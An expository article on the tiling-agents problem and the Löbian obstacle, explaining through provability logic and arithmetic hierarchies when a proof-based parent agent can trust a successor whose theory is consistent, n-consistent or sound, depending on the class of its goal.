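# Consistency and soundness as grounds for approving a successor agent

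## How a proof-based agent decides whether to build a successor

A proof-based agent is an idealised decision-maker that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action achieves its goal. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reasoning and acting systems can do in principle, use such agents to study self-improvement. They ask when an agent (the parent) can approve building another agent (the successor), perhaps a more capable one, to act in its place. If the successor also acts only on proofs, the parent seems to have an excellent reason to approve it, since a proof will support everything the successor does. To use this reason, the parent must infer "the action is good" from "the successor will have proved that its action is good". Most of the difficulty lies in this inference, although it looks trivial.

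Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the standard model of this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it can approve successors built on the same pattern as itself. The agents in the model reason in a formal theory of arithmetic.

### Theories, proofs and the box

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a machine can decide whether any given finite sequence of formulas is a proof. The machine only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

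The base theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. A few of its axioms govern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express. Each states that if 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them. Throughout, a theory T is a set of axioms that includes those of PA and that a computer can list, together with everything that follows from them. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

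PA is a theory of numbers, but it can express a great deal about machines because programs, the steps of a computation and proofs are all finite strings of symbols, and any finite string can be coded as a number. The sentence "there is a proof of φ in T" therefore translates into arithmetic, roughly as "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T". This arithmetic sentence is written □φ, or □_T φ when the theory needs to be named. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself can prove, refute or leave undecided. An agent that reasons in T can therefore reason about what another agent will be able to prove.

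### Five classes of sentence

Logicians sort the sentences of arithmetic by their unbounded quantifiers, which are the phrases "there is a number" and "for all numbers" used with no upper limit. The everyday examples below assume that the calendar never ends and that an observer can check any single day.

| Class | Form | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | no unbounded quantifier | It rained on at least one day last week. |
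| Σ1 | there is … | Some day the phone will ring. |
| Π1 | for all … | The bridge never falls down. |
| Σ2 | there is … for all … | From some day on, the tap never drips again. |
| Π2 | for all … there is … | For every letter, a reply comes sooner or later. |

The classes differ in what it takes to settle a sentence. A finite search settles any Δ0 sentence, whether it is true or false. If a Σ1 sentence such as "the phone will ring someday" is true, waiting long enough will confirm it, but no length of silence refutes it. One collapse refutes a Π1 sentence such as "the bridge will never collapse", though no number of years without a collapse confirms it. Finite observation may never settle a Σ2 or Π2 sentence either way. Every Σ1 or Π1 sentence also counts as both Σ2 and Π2, since a quantifier can be added without changing the sentence's meaning.

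An agent's possible goals fall into these classes. "The button gets pressed at some time" is Σ1. A safety goal is typically Π1. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the example that, for every time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ. The sentence □φ is Σ1 because it has the form "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", and a machine can check any candidate.

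What follows relies heavily on the fact that T proves every true Σ1 sentence. For example, "there is a number x such that x·x + x = 42" is true because of the number 6, and PA can calculate that 6·6 + 6 = 42 and conclude that such a number exists. The same method works for any true Σ1 sentence, because some number makes it true and checking that number involves only finitely many cases. A phrase like "for all y below 10", for instance, expands into ten separate claims. These proofs don't use the induction axioms. *Robinson Arithmetic is Σ1-complete* (2013), following a textbook by Peter Smith, explains that all true Σ1 sentences are already provable in Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory consisting of PA without induction.

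T proves every true Σ1 sentence, but if T is consistent, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a true Π1 ("for all") sentence that T cannot prove. T's ability to prove the true Σ1 sentences also does not guarantee that it proves no false ones. That property, known as 1-consistency, is an additional assumption about T.

### The parent's derivation

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the parent is A1 and the successor is A0. Both want to achieve a goal, which the sentence G describes. For each action b that A0 could take, b also stands for the sentence "A0 takes action b". The sentence b → G then means "if A0 takes b, the goal is achieved". It is false only if A0 takes b and the goal is not achieved.

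A0 follows a single rule, which is to take an action b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. A1 follows the same rule, and one of its possible actions is building A0. So A1 may build A0 only after proving in T that doing so achieves the goal G. Approving an action on the basis of such a proof is called licensing.

A1 has A0's design in front of it. It reasons in T, on the supposition that it builds A0, as follows:

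1. For every action b: b → □(b → G). If A0 takes b, there is a proof in T of b → G.
2. For every action b: □(b → G) → (b → G). If there is a proof in T of b → G, then b → G is true. **(This is the missing step.)**
3. For every action b: b → (b → G). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. For every action b: b → G. This is line 3 without the redundant second "if A0 takes b".

Line 4 is the conclusion the parent wants, that any action A0 takes achieves the goal. Lines 3 and 4 follow by elementary logic, so the argument depends on the first two lines.

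A1 establishes line 1 by reading A0's program and seeing that the part that controls the motors stays idle until the proof checker has accepted a proof of the right sentence. This is the kind of fact about a program that PA handles well. A1 does not need to know whether A0 searches for proofs by brute force or by a method A1 could never have devised, because either way the checker must accept a proof before the motors can run.

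Inspecting A0's program, however thoroughly, cannot establish line 2, because line 2 can be false even when A0 works correctly. Suppose one of T's axioms falsely states that a certain lever opens a certain valve. A0's checker receives a valid proof, based on this axiom, that pulling the lever achieves the goal, and it correctly accepts the proof. A0 pulls the lever and the valve stays shut. Line 1 is true, but line 2 is false because of the error in T.

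A1 also reasons in T, which limits how far it can doubt T. It accepts each axiom of T and asserts each theorem that it proves. Asserting in advance that everything provable in T is true goes further, because it is a general claim about infinitely many proofs, nearly all of which A1 has never seen. This claim is not among the axioms of PA. Logicians call a collection of sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ, a reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, T can prove such a sentence about its own proofs only if it can already prove φ.

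### When the successor finds nothing to do

Line 4 leaves open the possibility that A0 may search for a proof, fail to find one, and take no action. A1 cannot rule this out by inspecting the design, because the design guarantees only that A0 will not act without a proof. If A1 had to prove outright that building A0 leads to G, it could almost never do so.

The model deals with this by weakening what the agents must prove. An action qualifies if it provably leads to ∅ or G, where ∅ means that nothing relevant to the goal happens and G means that the goal is reached. Suppose the environment consists of two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and the goal is for the two numbers to have sum 8 and product 12. The only solution is 2 and 6, in either order. A successor writes these numbers into the registers if it finds a suitable proof, and otherwise leaves the registers unchanged.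 A1 can prove that one or the other will happen without knowing which. The condition excludes a successor that writes the wrong numbers, such as 3 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 15.

With this change, A1 also needs the premise that nothing happens if A0 takes no action, which is usually easy to establish. Together with line 4, which covers the case where A0 acts, this premise lets A1 conclude that building A0 leads to ∅ or G. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and G can stand for the whole clause.

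A licence of this kind certifies that a successor is harmless but provides little evidence that it is useful. For example, a successor that never finds a proof of anything would pass. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because the parent can judge informally whether a successor is likely to be good at finding actions, such as by looking at its record on similar problems. The parent needs a formal proof of harmlessness because it cannot risk being wrong about that.

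### Why the parent cannot wait for the proof

A1 might try to avoid line 2 by checking A0's proof. Suppose A0 has found a proof of b → G for some particular b and gives it to A1. Once A1 has checked every line, it has its own proof in T of b → G and can assert the sentence on that basis. It doesn't need to assume that T is reliable in general, or that A0 is reliable at all.

In that case T also proves □(b → G) → (b → G), because it already proves b → G. So line 2 needs no further justification for any sentence A1 has already proved. The problem arises only for sentences A1 has not proved, which are the ones it would build a successor for.

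A1 has to approve the design before A0 exists or has proved anything. It could in principle try to work out in advance which proofs A0 will find, but this would defeat the purpose of building A0. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Someone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Programmers who build a chess machine stronger than themselves therefore cannot predict its individual moves, even as they grow more confident that it will win. Likewise, if a successor is to be better than its parent at finding good actions, the parent has to approve it without knowing what those actions will be.

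In the formal model, this becomes a restriction on the sentences A1 may use. The successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers. A1 can prove "for every action b that A0 takes, there is a proof of b → G", as in line 1, but it may not rely on a theorem that A0 will write 2 into the first register and 6 into the second. In the register example, A1 could solve the problem itself with school algebra and would not need a successor. The example is small so that the reader can follow it, and the restriction keeps the argument general enough to cover problems A1 cannot solve.

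A reader commenting on the same Arbital page objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's every move by executing its program with pencil and paper. This is right in principle, though the reader grants that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. But simulating a successor does not help the parent much. A parent that simulated its successor to the end would have done all of the successor's work and would have the specific proof, so it could take the action itself. The successor's choice will also usually depend on observations that nobody has made yet, so the parent would have to repeat the simulation for every observation the successor might make.

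Alternatively, A1 could stay involved, checking the proof for each action A0 proposes and allowing no action without its consent. This works, and line 2 never comes up. But A0 then only suggests actions and is no longer an independent agent. A1 must also continue to exist, with its old proof checker and theory, for as long as A0 is in use. A parent that wants to replace its own program cannot do this, because only the successor remains after the replacement.

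### The same gap in a richer model

The agents so far either reach their goal or miss it, whereas Fallenstein and Soares give their agents degrees of success. Each agent has a fallback policy, a default way of acting that may be as simple as doing nothing, and an intelligent component called the suggester that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility (its average value over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of the fallback action. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it follows the fallback policy. The fallback policy has the same role here as "nothing happens" in the simpler model.

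Suppose that such an agent, with theory T, considers building another of the same kind, with theory T′. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, separates what the parent has to prove into distinct requirements:

- The successor either takes its own fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good.
- The successor's fallback policy does at least as well as the parent's.
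- The parent's action really does put the successor's program in place.
- What T′ proves is true: for every formula φ(n) with one variable, and for every number n, if φ(n) has a proof in T′ then φ(n).

It is not enough that these statements hold. T must prove them, since the parent acts on proofs and not on facts.

The first requirement is the same as line 1, and the parent can establish it by inspecting the successor's program. Soares notes that the successor need not share the parent's code, as long as the parent can prove this property of it. The second and third requirements concern the environment and can be relaxed somewhat. A parent can rarely be certain that its attempt to install a program will succeed, because of cosmic rays, hardware faults and interference from other agents. Soares therefore requires the parent to prove only that the attempt is better than the parent's fallback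 action, accounting for the chance of failure and assuming that the successor does no better than its own fallback policy.

None of these adjustments affects the fourth requirement, line 2, which is the only one on the list that concerns the theories themselves rather than the program or the world. As Soares points out, his proof is the one by Fallenstein and Soares with the terms translated, so it does not independently confirm the 2013 analysis. It does show that the gap remains when expected utility replaces all-or-nothing goals and installation becomes uncertain, so the gap did not result from the first model's crude notion of success.

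The gap is so irritating because, as Fallenstein and Soares also observe, the human designers of such an agent justify their design with exactly the argument that the parent would like to use. They reason that the agent will either fall back or act on a valid proof, so it will do at least as well as the fallback policy as long as the theorems of T are true. Nobody finds this suspicious. But the designers are reasoning from outside T, and they believe its theorems are true because they have thought about the axioms and find them convincing. The parent has to prove the corresponding statement about T′ inside T, which means that T has to prove its own trustworthiness if T and T′ are the same theory.

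### How much trust the missing step needs

Fallenstein and Soares call the use of formal logic to reason about the environment "not a realistic assumption". They defend it as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, if not about the physical world, and because they expect many features of the analysis to reappear in frameworks without formal proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduced a later paper by the same pair, grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but describes the proof-based setting as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

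Some researchers have since moved away from proof-based agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility and do not have to prove anything before they act. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Their work bears on how closely the proof-based model resembles agents that anyone would build, but it does not resolve the logical question. An agent that requires proof, whether for all its actions or only for the few where it wants very high confidence, still needs some basis for line 2.

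What is the weakest belief about the successor's theory that would supply this line? Soundness, the property that everything the theory proves about the natural numbers is true, would be enough, but it seems stronger than necessary. Line 2 concerns only sentences of the form b → G, so an agent with a simple goal might need only correspondingly limited trust.

Consistency, the property that a theory does not prove a contradiction, is at the other end of the scale. Popular accounts of the problem often say that this is what must be established. According to Sevilla Molina, in *Löbstacle*, an agent that wants to add axioms to its knowledge base must first prove that the enlarged system is consistent, because an inconsistent system entails every statement. A successor with an inconsistent theory could prove b → G for every b, and so could justify anything it considered. But consistency guarantees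 only that if the successor's theory proves b → G, it does not also prove the negation. Line 2 requires the parent to know that b → G is true, and a consistent theory can still be wrong about levers and valves.

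## What a consistency statement says and what a soundness schema says

A consistent theory can be wrong about pure arithmetic as well as about levers. To see how far a proof of consistency protects the parent, we can write trust in consistency and trust in soundness as sentences of arithmetic that the parent might prove.

### Consistency is one sentence

Let ⊥ be the absurdity 0 = 1. The consistency statement Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which means "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". It is a Π1 sentence, because a machine can check whether any given number codes such a proof, and a single number that does would refute it. Any other absurdity would work equally well, since a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence.

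Con(T) is an instance of the reflection schema. Putting ⊥ for φ in □φ → φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that any sentence T refutes would serve as well as ⊥. A parent that has proved Con(T) therefore has one instance of the schema, but line 2 of its derivation needs the instances in which φ is b → G.

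The box in Con(T) must stand for provability in the ordinary sense, because other definitions can make the consistency statement trivial to prove. In his lecture notes on Logic Matters, Peter Smith calls a proof "consistency-minded" if no proof with a smaller code number establishes the opposite conclusion. In a consistent theory every proof is consistency-minded, so the new definition picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet a modest fragment of PA proves, for any theory, even an inconsistent one, that it has no consistency-minded proofs of both a sentence and its negation, since the proof with the smaller code number would disqualify the other. A parent that accepted this result as evidence of consistency would approve any successor.

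### Full soundness needs a schema

The language of arithmetic cannot express soundness as "for every sentence φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true". That would require an arithmetical formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches the argument. Suppose that T is consistent and that, for some formula True(x), it proves True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. A standard construction yields a sentence L, which amounts to "L is not true", such that T proves L ↔ ¬True(L). T also proves True(L) ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent.

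Logicians avoid the problem by leaving out the word "true". Instead of asserting that "the phone will ring" is true, one can assert that the phone will ring. The general claim then becomes the infinite list of sentences □φ → φ, a reflection schema called local reflection. A machine can print the list, so T together with local reflection for T is again a theory in the sense used here.

### One action or any action

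Suppose A0 can pull any of three levers. Line 2 of the parent's derivation then consists of three sentences, one per lever, and each is an instance of local reflection. The parent can join them with "and".

In the register example, however, A0 can write any two numbers, and no finite list covers its possible actions. The action has to become a variable, and line 2 becomes a single general sentence:

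∀b (□(b → G) → (b → G))

This is an instance of uniform reflection, the schema ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), which has one sentence for each formula φ(x). Inside the box, x stands for a particular number, so when x is 7, □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence φ(7). Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, writes the parent's requirement in this form, and the last item on Soares's list is also uniform reflection.

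A parent cannot reach the general sentence by collecting local instances, because a proof is finite and uses only finitely many of them. Weaver gives an example of the distance between "each" and "all". Let S be a consistent theory that includes PA, and let A(g) be the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every sentence A(0), A(1), A(2), … has a proof in S:

- If g does not code such a proof, a mechanical check establishes this, and the check itself can serve as a proof of A(g).
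- If g does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).

If S could infer "every A(g) is true" from "every A(g) has a proof", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Uniform reflection would allow this inference.

### Restricted soundness is one sentence again

Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate for the whole language of arithmetic, but not for a limited class of sentences. A Σ1 sentence is true when some number passes a mechanical check, so PA can express "φ is a true Σ1 sentence" as "φ is a Σ1 sentence, and some number passes its check". A truth predicate for Σ2 sentences needs one more quantifier, and each class after that needs another. Every class has its own predicate, but no single formula has enough quantifiers for all of them.

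The liar argument does not produce a contradiction here, because the sentence "this is not a true Σ1 sentence" is Π1, and the equivalence between φ and "φ is true" only has to hold for φ in Σ1.

A theory is Γ-sound if all its theorems in the class Γ are true. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, formalise this as a single sentence, RFN_Γ(T): for every φ in Γ, if T proves φ, then φ satisfies the truth predicate for Γ. Elementary arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, proves that this sentence has the same consequences as uniform reflection for all formulas in Γ. A parent can therefore state in one sentence that a successor's theory is Σ1-sound, although no single sentence of arithmetic states that the theory is sound.

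### A consistent successor that fails

Suppose a machine checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, … in order and halts if it finds one that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The goal G is that the machine halts, and the action b is to start it and wait. PA is consistent, so the machine will run forever and b will not achieve G.

The successor reasons in the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the false additional axiom that PA is inconsistent. It finds the following proof:

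1. Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. This is the axiom ¬Con(PA).
2. Once started, the machine checks the numbers in order, so it eventually reaches the first number of this kind.
3. The machine halts there. Therefore b → G.

The proof is valid, and the successor's checker correctly accepts it. The successor starts the machine and waits.

The parent reasons in PA + Con(PA), which is PA with the true additional axiom that PA is consistent. It can prove that the successor's theory is consistent:

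1. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a contradiction. Then PA alone proves that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and so PA proves Con(PA).
2. If PA proves Con(PA), then PA is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second theorem for PA, and PA itself can prove it.
3. But PA is consistent, by the parent's axiom. So PA + ¬Con(PA) does not prove a contradiction.

Step 2 is a special case of the principle □(□A → A) → □A, which is given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. When A is ⊥, the part in brackets is Con(PA), and the principle becomes "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves ⊥".

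The parent can also prove directly from Con(PA) that the machine never halts. It can prove that the successor has a proof of b → G, by writing that proof out and checking it. If consistency were the test for a licence, the parent would approve the successor even though it could prove that the successor's plan will fail.

The same false axiom supports worse plans than waiting forever, which may seem harmless and close to the outcome ∅ in which nothing relevant happens. Suppose the goal is for the heating in a house to be on at some later time, and the action is to switch the heating off, start the machine, and switch the heating back on when the machine halts. The successor can prove that this action achieves the goal, but the machine never halts, so the heating stays off.

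Nobody would choose ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, and this parent can easily reject the successor because ¬Con(PA) contradicts the parent's own theory. But rejecting it on that ground relies on the parent's belief that the axiom is false, which is a judgement about soundness. The parent can make that judgement only because its theory refutes the axiom. If the successor's false theorem concerned a question that the parent's theory left open, the parent would still have the proof of consistency but no warning that the theorem was false.

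### Consistency guarantees the truth of Π1 theorems

The successor's false theorem, that the machine halts if started, is a Σ1 sentence. A consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences but not false Π1 sentences. Suppose T proves "the bridge never falls down", but the bridge falls on day 412. A finite check of day 412 confirms the fall, so T also proves "the bridge falls on day 412" and contradicts itself.

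The same proof works in general. Let φ be a Π1 sentence "for all x, ψ(x)", where a finite check settles ψ(n) for each number n. Suppose that T proves φ but φ is false. Then ψ(n) is false for some number n. The check can be carried out in T, so T proves ¬ψ(n) and therefore ¬φ. Since T also proves φ, it is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which counts as a false Π1 sentence. So T is consistent if and only if it is Π1-sound.

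This argument describes T from outside, but a parent that acts only on proofs has to carry out the reasoning in its own theory. The Logic Matters notes give a formal derivation for a theory reasoning about itself. It works equally well for a parent that has proved Con(T′) for a successor's theory T′. Here φ is any Π1 sentence and □ means provability in T′:

1. Suppose ¬φ. This is a Σ1 sentence, and T′ proves every true Σ1 sentence, so □¬φ.
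2. If □φ also held, T′ would prove both φ and ¬φ, so □⊥ would hold.
3. Con(T′) excludes □⊥. So if ¬φ, then ¬□φ.
4. Equivalently, □φ → φ.

Step 1 requires the parent to prove that T′ proves every true Σ1 sentence, which PA is strong enough to do. Fallenstein observes that the reasoning also works for formulas with a variable, because a machine can still check a counterexample to φ(x). The parent therefore obtains uniform reflection for Π1 formulas, an infinite schema, from the single sentence Con(T′). According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), even S¹₂, an arithmetic far weaker than PA, proves the equivalence of consistency and reflection for universal sentences whose individual cases are easy to compute.

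Consistency can be described as a limited form of soundness. In *A classification of incompleteness statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2025) restate Gödel's second theorem in these terms: no sufficiently strong Π1-sound theory proves its own Π1-soundness if a computer can list its theorems.

### Where the argument breaks down

The argument fails for a false Σ1 sentence. Suppose T proves "some day the phone will ring", and the phone never rings. For each day, T can prove that the phone does not ring on that day. To contradict the false theorem, T would have to prove that the phone never rings. This sentence is Π1 and true, but T does not prove every true Π1 sentence. If T does not prove this one, it can prove the false sentence and still be consistent.

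For each particular number, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves that some number does. These theorems cannot all be true of the natural numbers, but deriving a contradiction from them would take infinitely many steps.

The Logic Matters notes argue that an error of this kind is in one way worse than inconsistency. A finite derivation of a contradiction exposes an inconsistent theory, and elementary logic is enough to check the derivation. If a theory proves a false sentence that PA cannot refute, exposing the error requires some other source of knowledge. Observing the successor would not provide it, because no amount of observation can refute a Σ1 sentence.

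### The ladder of n-consistency

There are many levels between Π1-soundness and full soundness. Łełyk and Walsh call a theory n-consistent if adding any true Πn sentence to its axioms does not produce a contradiction. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency, because Π0 sentences have no unbounded quantifiers and T already proves all the true ones. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not 1-consistent, since Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence that contradicts the added axiom.

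Łełyk and Walsh state that, for any theory that includes elementary arithmetic, three properties are equivalent:

- T is n-consistent.
- T is Σn-sound.
- T is Π(n+1)-sound.

Negation links n-consistency to Σn-soundness. If T proves a false Σn sentence, its negation is a true Πn sentence that contradicts T. Conversely, if a true Πn sentence contradicts T, T proves its negation, which is a false Σn sentence. For this reason, *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) describes reflection as the contrapositive of n-consistency.

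Σn-soundness implies Π(n+1)-soundness. Suppose T proves a false Π(n+1) sentence "for all x, σ(x)", where σ(x) is Σn. Then σ(k) is false for some number k. T proves σ(k), because it follows from the general sentence, so T proves a false Σn sentence. The converse holds because every Σn sentence also counts as Π(n+1). Inside a theory, this argument needs uniform reflection, because k could be any number. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) accordingly states the equivalence for the uniform versions of restricted reflection.

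| Level | Equivalent soundness | A false theorem that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | "The bridge never falls down", when one day it falls |
| 1-consistency | Σ1 and Π2 | "Some day the phone will ring", when it never rings |
| 2-consistency | Σ2 and Π3 | "From some day on, the tap never drips again", when it drips forever |
| n-consistency for every n | All classes | Any false sentence of arithmetic |

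Each level is stronger than the one before. Łełyk and Walsh cite a generalisation of Gödel's second theorem: a theory cannot prove its own n-consistency even with true Σ(n+1) axioms added, as long as the result is consistent. Adding to PA the axiom that PA is not n-consistent therefore gives a theory that is n-consistent but not (n+1)-consistent. It is not (n+1)-consistent because the new axiom is a false Σ(n+1) sentence. It is n-consistent because, if a true Πn sentence contradicted the new axiom, PA together with that sentence would prove the n-consistency of PA, which the theorem excludes. The successor with the machine is the case n = 0. At every level, some successor would pass a test for n-consistency and still prove a false Σ(n+1) sentence.

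The same theorem shows that the difference between local and uniform reflection matters for Σ1 sentences. The sentences □φ → φ with φ in Σ1 are all true exactly when T is 1-consistent, and in this sense the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right to describe reflection restricted to Σ1 sentences as equivalent to 1-consistency. As axioms, however, these sentences are weaker than the statement that T is 1-consistent. Each of them is Σ2, and if T is sound they are all true, so T does not prove its own 1-consistency even with all of them added as axioms. A parent that faces unboundedly many actions and a Σ1 goal therefore cannot replace the single sentence stating 1-consistency with the list of local reflection sentences.

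Restricted reflection also has mathematical content. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) recalls Leivant's theorem that restricted reflection over primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, corresponds to induction axioms of limited complexity. Someone who goes from using that weak theory to trusting its theorems may therefore accept new principles about numbers.

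The level a parent needs depends on the class of b → G. If a finite check settles whether A0 took action b, b → G belongs to the same class as G, whether that is Π1, Σ1 or Π2. A single proof that T′ is 1-consistent gives the parent line 2 for every action, both for the Σ1 goal that the phone rings some day and for the Π2 goal that every letter gets a reply.

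## Goals for which consistency is enough

For some goals, the parent needs less than 1-consistency. Fallenstein pointed out that a proof of Con(T′) is enough if b is Δ0 and G is Π1, because b → G is then Π1. Take the goal "for every time t, the world is intact at t". The sentence b → G then means "for every time t, either A0 does not take b or the world is intact at t", and a finite check settles the part after "for every time t". A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentences, so Con(T′) lets the parent prove line 2 for every action. Fallenstein used this to show that agents with such goals could rely on an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next consistent, but it also helps a single parent with a single successor.

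### A parent with one extra axiom

Suppose the parent reasons in PA + Con(PA), the successor A0 reasons in PA, and the goal G is that the world is never destroyed. The parent can argue as follows for any action b:

1. If A0 takes b, PA proves b → G. The parent knows this from A0's program.
2. Suppose A0 takes b and the world is destroyed anyway, at some time t.
3. A long enough simulation of the world would confirm both facts. PA can reproduce the simulation as a calculation, so PA proves that A0 takes b and that the world is destroyed at time t.
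4. This contradicts b → G, which PA also proves. So PA is inconsistent.
5. But PA is consistent, by the parent's extra axiom. So if A0 takes b, the world is never destroyed.

The parent only has to prove that if the world were destroyed, a calculation showing its destruction would exist. It does not run the simulation in step 3.

The same parent could even approve a successor that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA), since it can prove that this theory is consistent. That would be a mistake for a Σ1 goal, because the successor wrongly expects a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA to halt, but the false belief does no harm for a "never" goal. Suppose a reservoir will overflow on day 412 unless a valve opens before then, and the successor considers having the machine open the valve when it halts. The successor can prove that the valve will open some day, but to prove that the reservoir never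 overflows, it would have to prove that the valve opens before day 412. It can calculate that the machine is still running on day 412, so if its theory is consistent, it cannot also prove that the valve opens in time.

### What the argument assumes about the world

Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", with two conditions. The world must be computable, meaning a program could generate its history, and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time t. The parent relies on the first condition in step 3, because otherwise PA might be unable to confirm by calculation that the world had been destroyed.

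The second condition keeps "the world is intact at time t" Δ0. Suppose a program generates each state of the world, with no known limit on how long it takes to produce the next one. "The world is intact at time t" would then mean "some run of the program, however long, produces an intact state for time t", which is Σ1. With "for every time t" in front, the goal would be Π2, and consistency would no longer be enough. A designer could restore a Π1 goal by asking only that no run ever produces a destroyed state, but a program that got stuck and produced no further states would also satisfy that goal.

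The condition on b can be looser than Fallenstein's. Under the definitions in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023), an implication from a Σ1 sentence to a Π1 sentence is itself Π1. So b can be "A0 opens the valve at some time", with no time specified. It cannot be an endless policy such as "A0 inspects the dam every day", which is Π1. With that policy as b, b → G means "either A0 misses an inspection some day, or the dam never fails". A consistent theory could prove this sentence from the false Σ1 theorem that A0 will miss an inspection.

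### Five kinds of goal

The table sorts goals by the property of the successor's theory that is enough for a licence. It assumes that b is Δ0 and that a finite check determines what the lamp does on any given day, and it uses Łełyk and Walsh's equivalences between levels of consistency and soundness.

| Kind of goal | Example | Class | Enough for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a fixed deadline | The lamp flashes before midnight. | Δ0 | Consistency |
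| Never | The lamp never overheats. | Π1 | Consistency |
| Eventually | Some day the lamp flashes. | Σ1 | 1-consistency |
| Always again | However late it is, the lamp will flash again. | Π2 | 1-consistency |
| Eventually for ever | From some day on, the lamp stays dark. | Σ2 | 2-consistency |

A deadline makes the goal decidable. If a successor's theory proves that the lamp flashes before midnight when it does not, the theory also proves by calculation that the lamp stays dark until midnight, so it is inconsistent. Even this simplest kind of goal requires consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

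"Always again" is a stronger goal than "eventually", because the lamp must flash infinitely often. But it requires no more trust, because every 1-consistent theory is also Π2-sound.

"Eventually for ever" requires more trust. For example, another machine goes through the proofs of PA in order. Whenever a proof establishes a Σ1 sentence, the machine tries the numbers 0, 1, 2, … until it finds one that makes the sentence true. It then flashes the lamp and moves on to the next proof. PA proves no false Σ1 sentences, so every search succeeds and the lamp keeps flashing for ever.

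Now suppose the goal is for the lamp to stay dark from some day on, and the successor reasons in PA with the false additional axiom that PA is not 1-consistent. This axiom implies that PA proves some false Σ1 sentence. The successor can therefore validly prove from its axioms that the machine, once started, will reach the first proof of such a sentence and search forever, leaving the lamp dark as the goal requires. The successor's theory is 1-consistent despite the false axiom, so a parent that tested only for 1-consistency would approve it.

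Many practical goals combine goals of several kinds. If the lamp must flash some day and must never overheat, a successor that proves it will achieve the combined goal has also proved each part. The parent then needs the level of trust that the more demanding part requires, here 1-consistency.

### Adding "or nothing happens"

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an action qualifies if it leads either to the goal or to nothing relevant happening. The agents therefore have to prove N ∨ G instead of G, where N is the sentence "nothing relevant happens". If N refers to a fixed period, it is decidable, so N ∨ G is in the same class as G. If N means that nothing relevant ever happens, it is Π1. When G is also Π1, so is N ∨ G, and consistency is still enough.

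The disjunction of a Π1 sentence N and a Σ1 goal G, such as "Either the lamp is never touched, or some day it flashes", is generally neither Π1 nor Σ1. It is both Σ2 and Π2, and because it is Π2, 1-consistency is enough, but consistency alone is not. If the successor touches the lamp, N is false, so the whole sentence is true only if the lamp flashes. A successor with a consistent but false theory can be wrong about whether it will.

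The parent needs no more trust for N ∨ G than for G alone:

1. Suppose T′ proves N ∨ G, but N is false.
2. Then ¬N is a true Σ1 sentence, so T′ proves ¬N.
3. It follows that T′ proves G.
4. G is Σ1, so if T′ is Σ1-sound, G is true.

Kogure and Kurahashi cite a more general result by the logician Lev Beklemishev about sentences built from Σ1 sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Local reflection for all sentences of arithmetic proves no more of these than local reflection for Σ1 sentences does. A parent therefore can prove no further conclusions of the form N ∨ G by accepting reflection for more complicated sentences.

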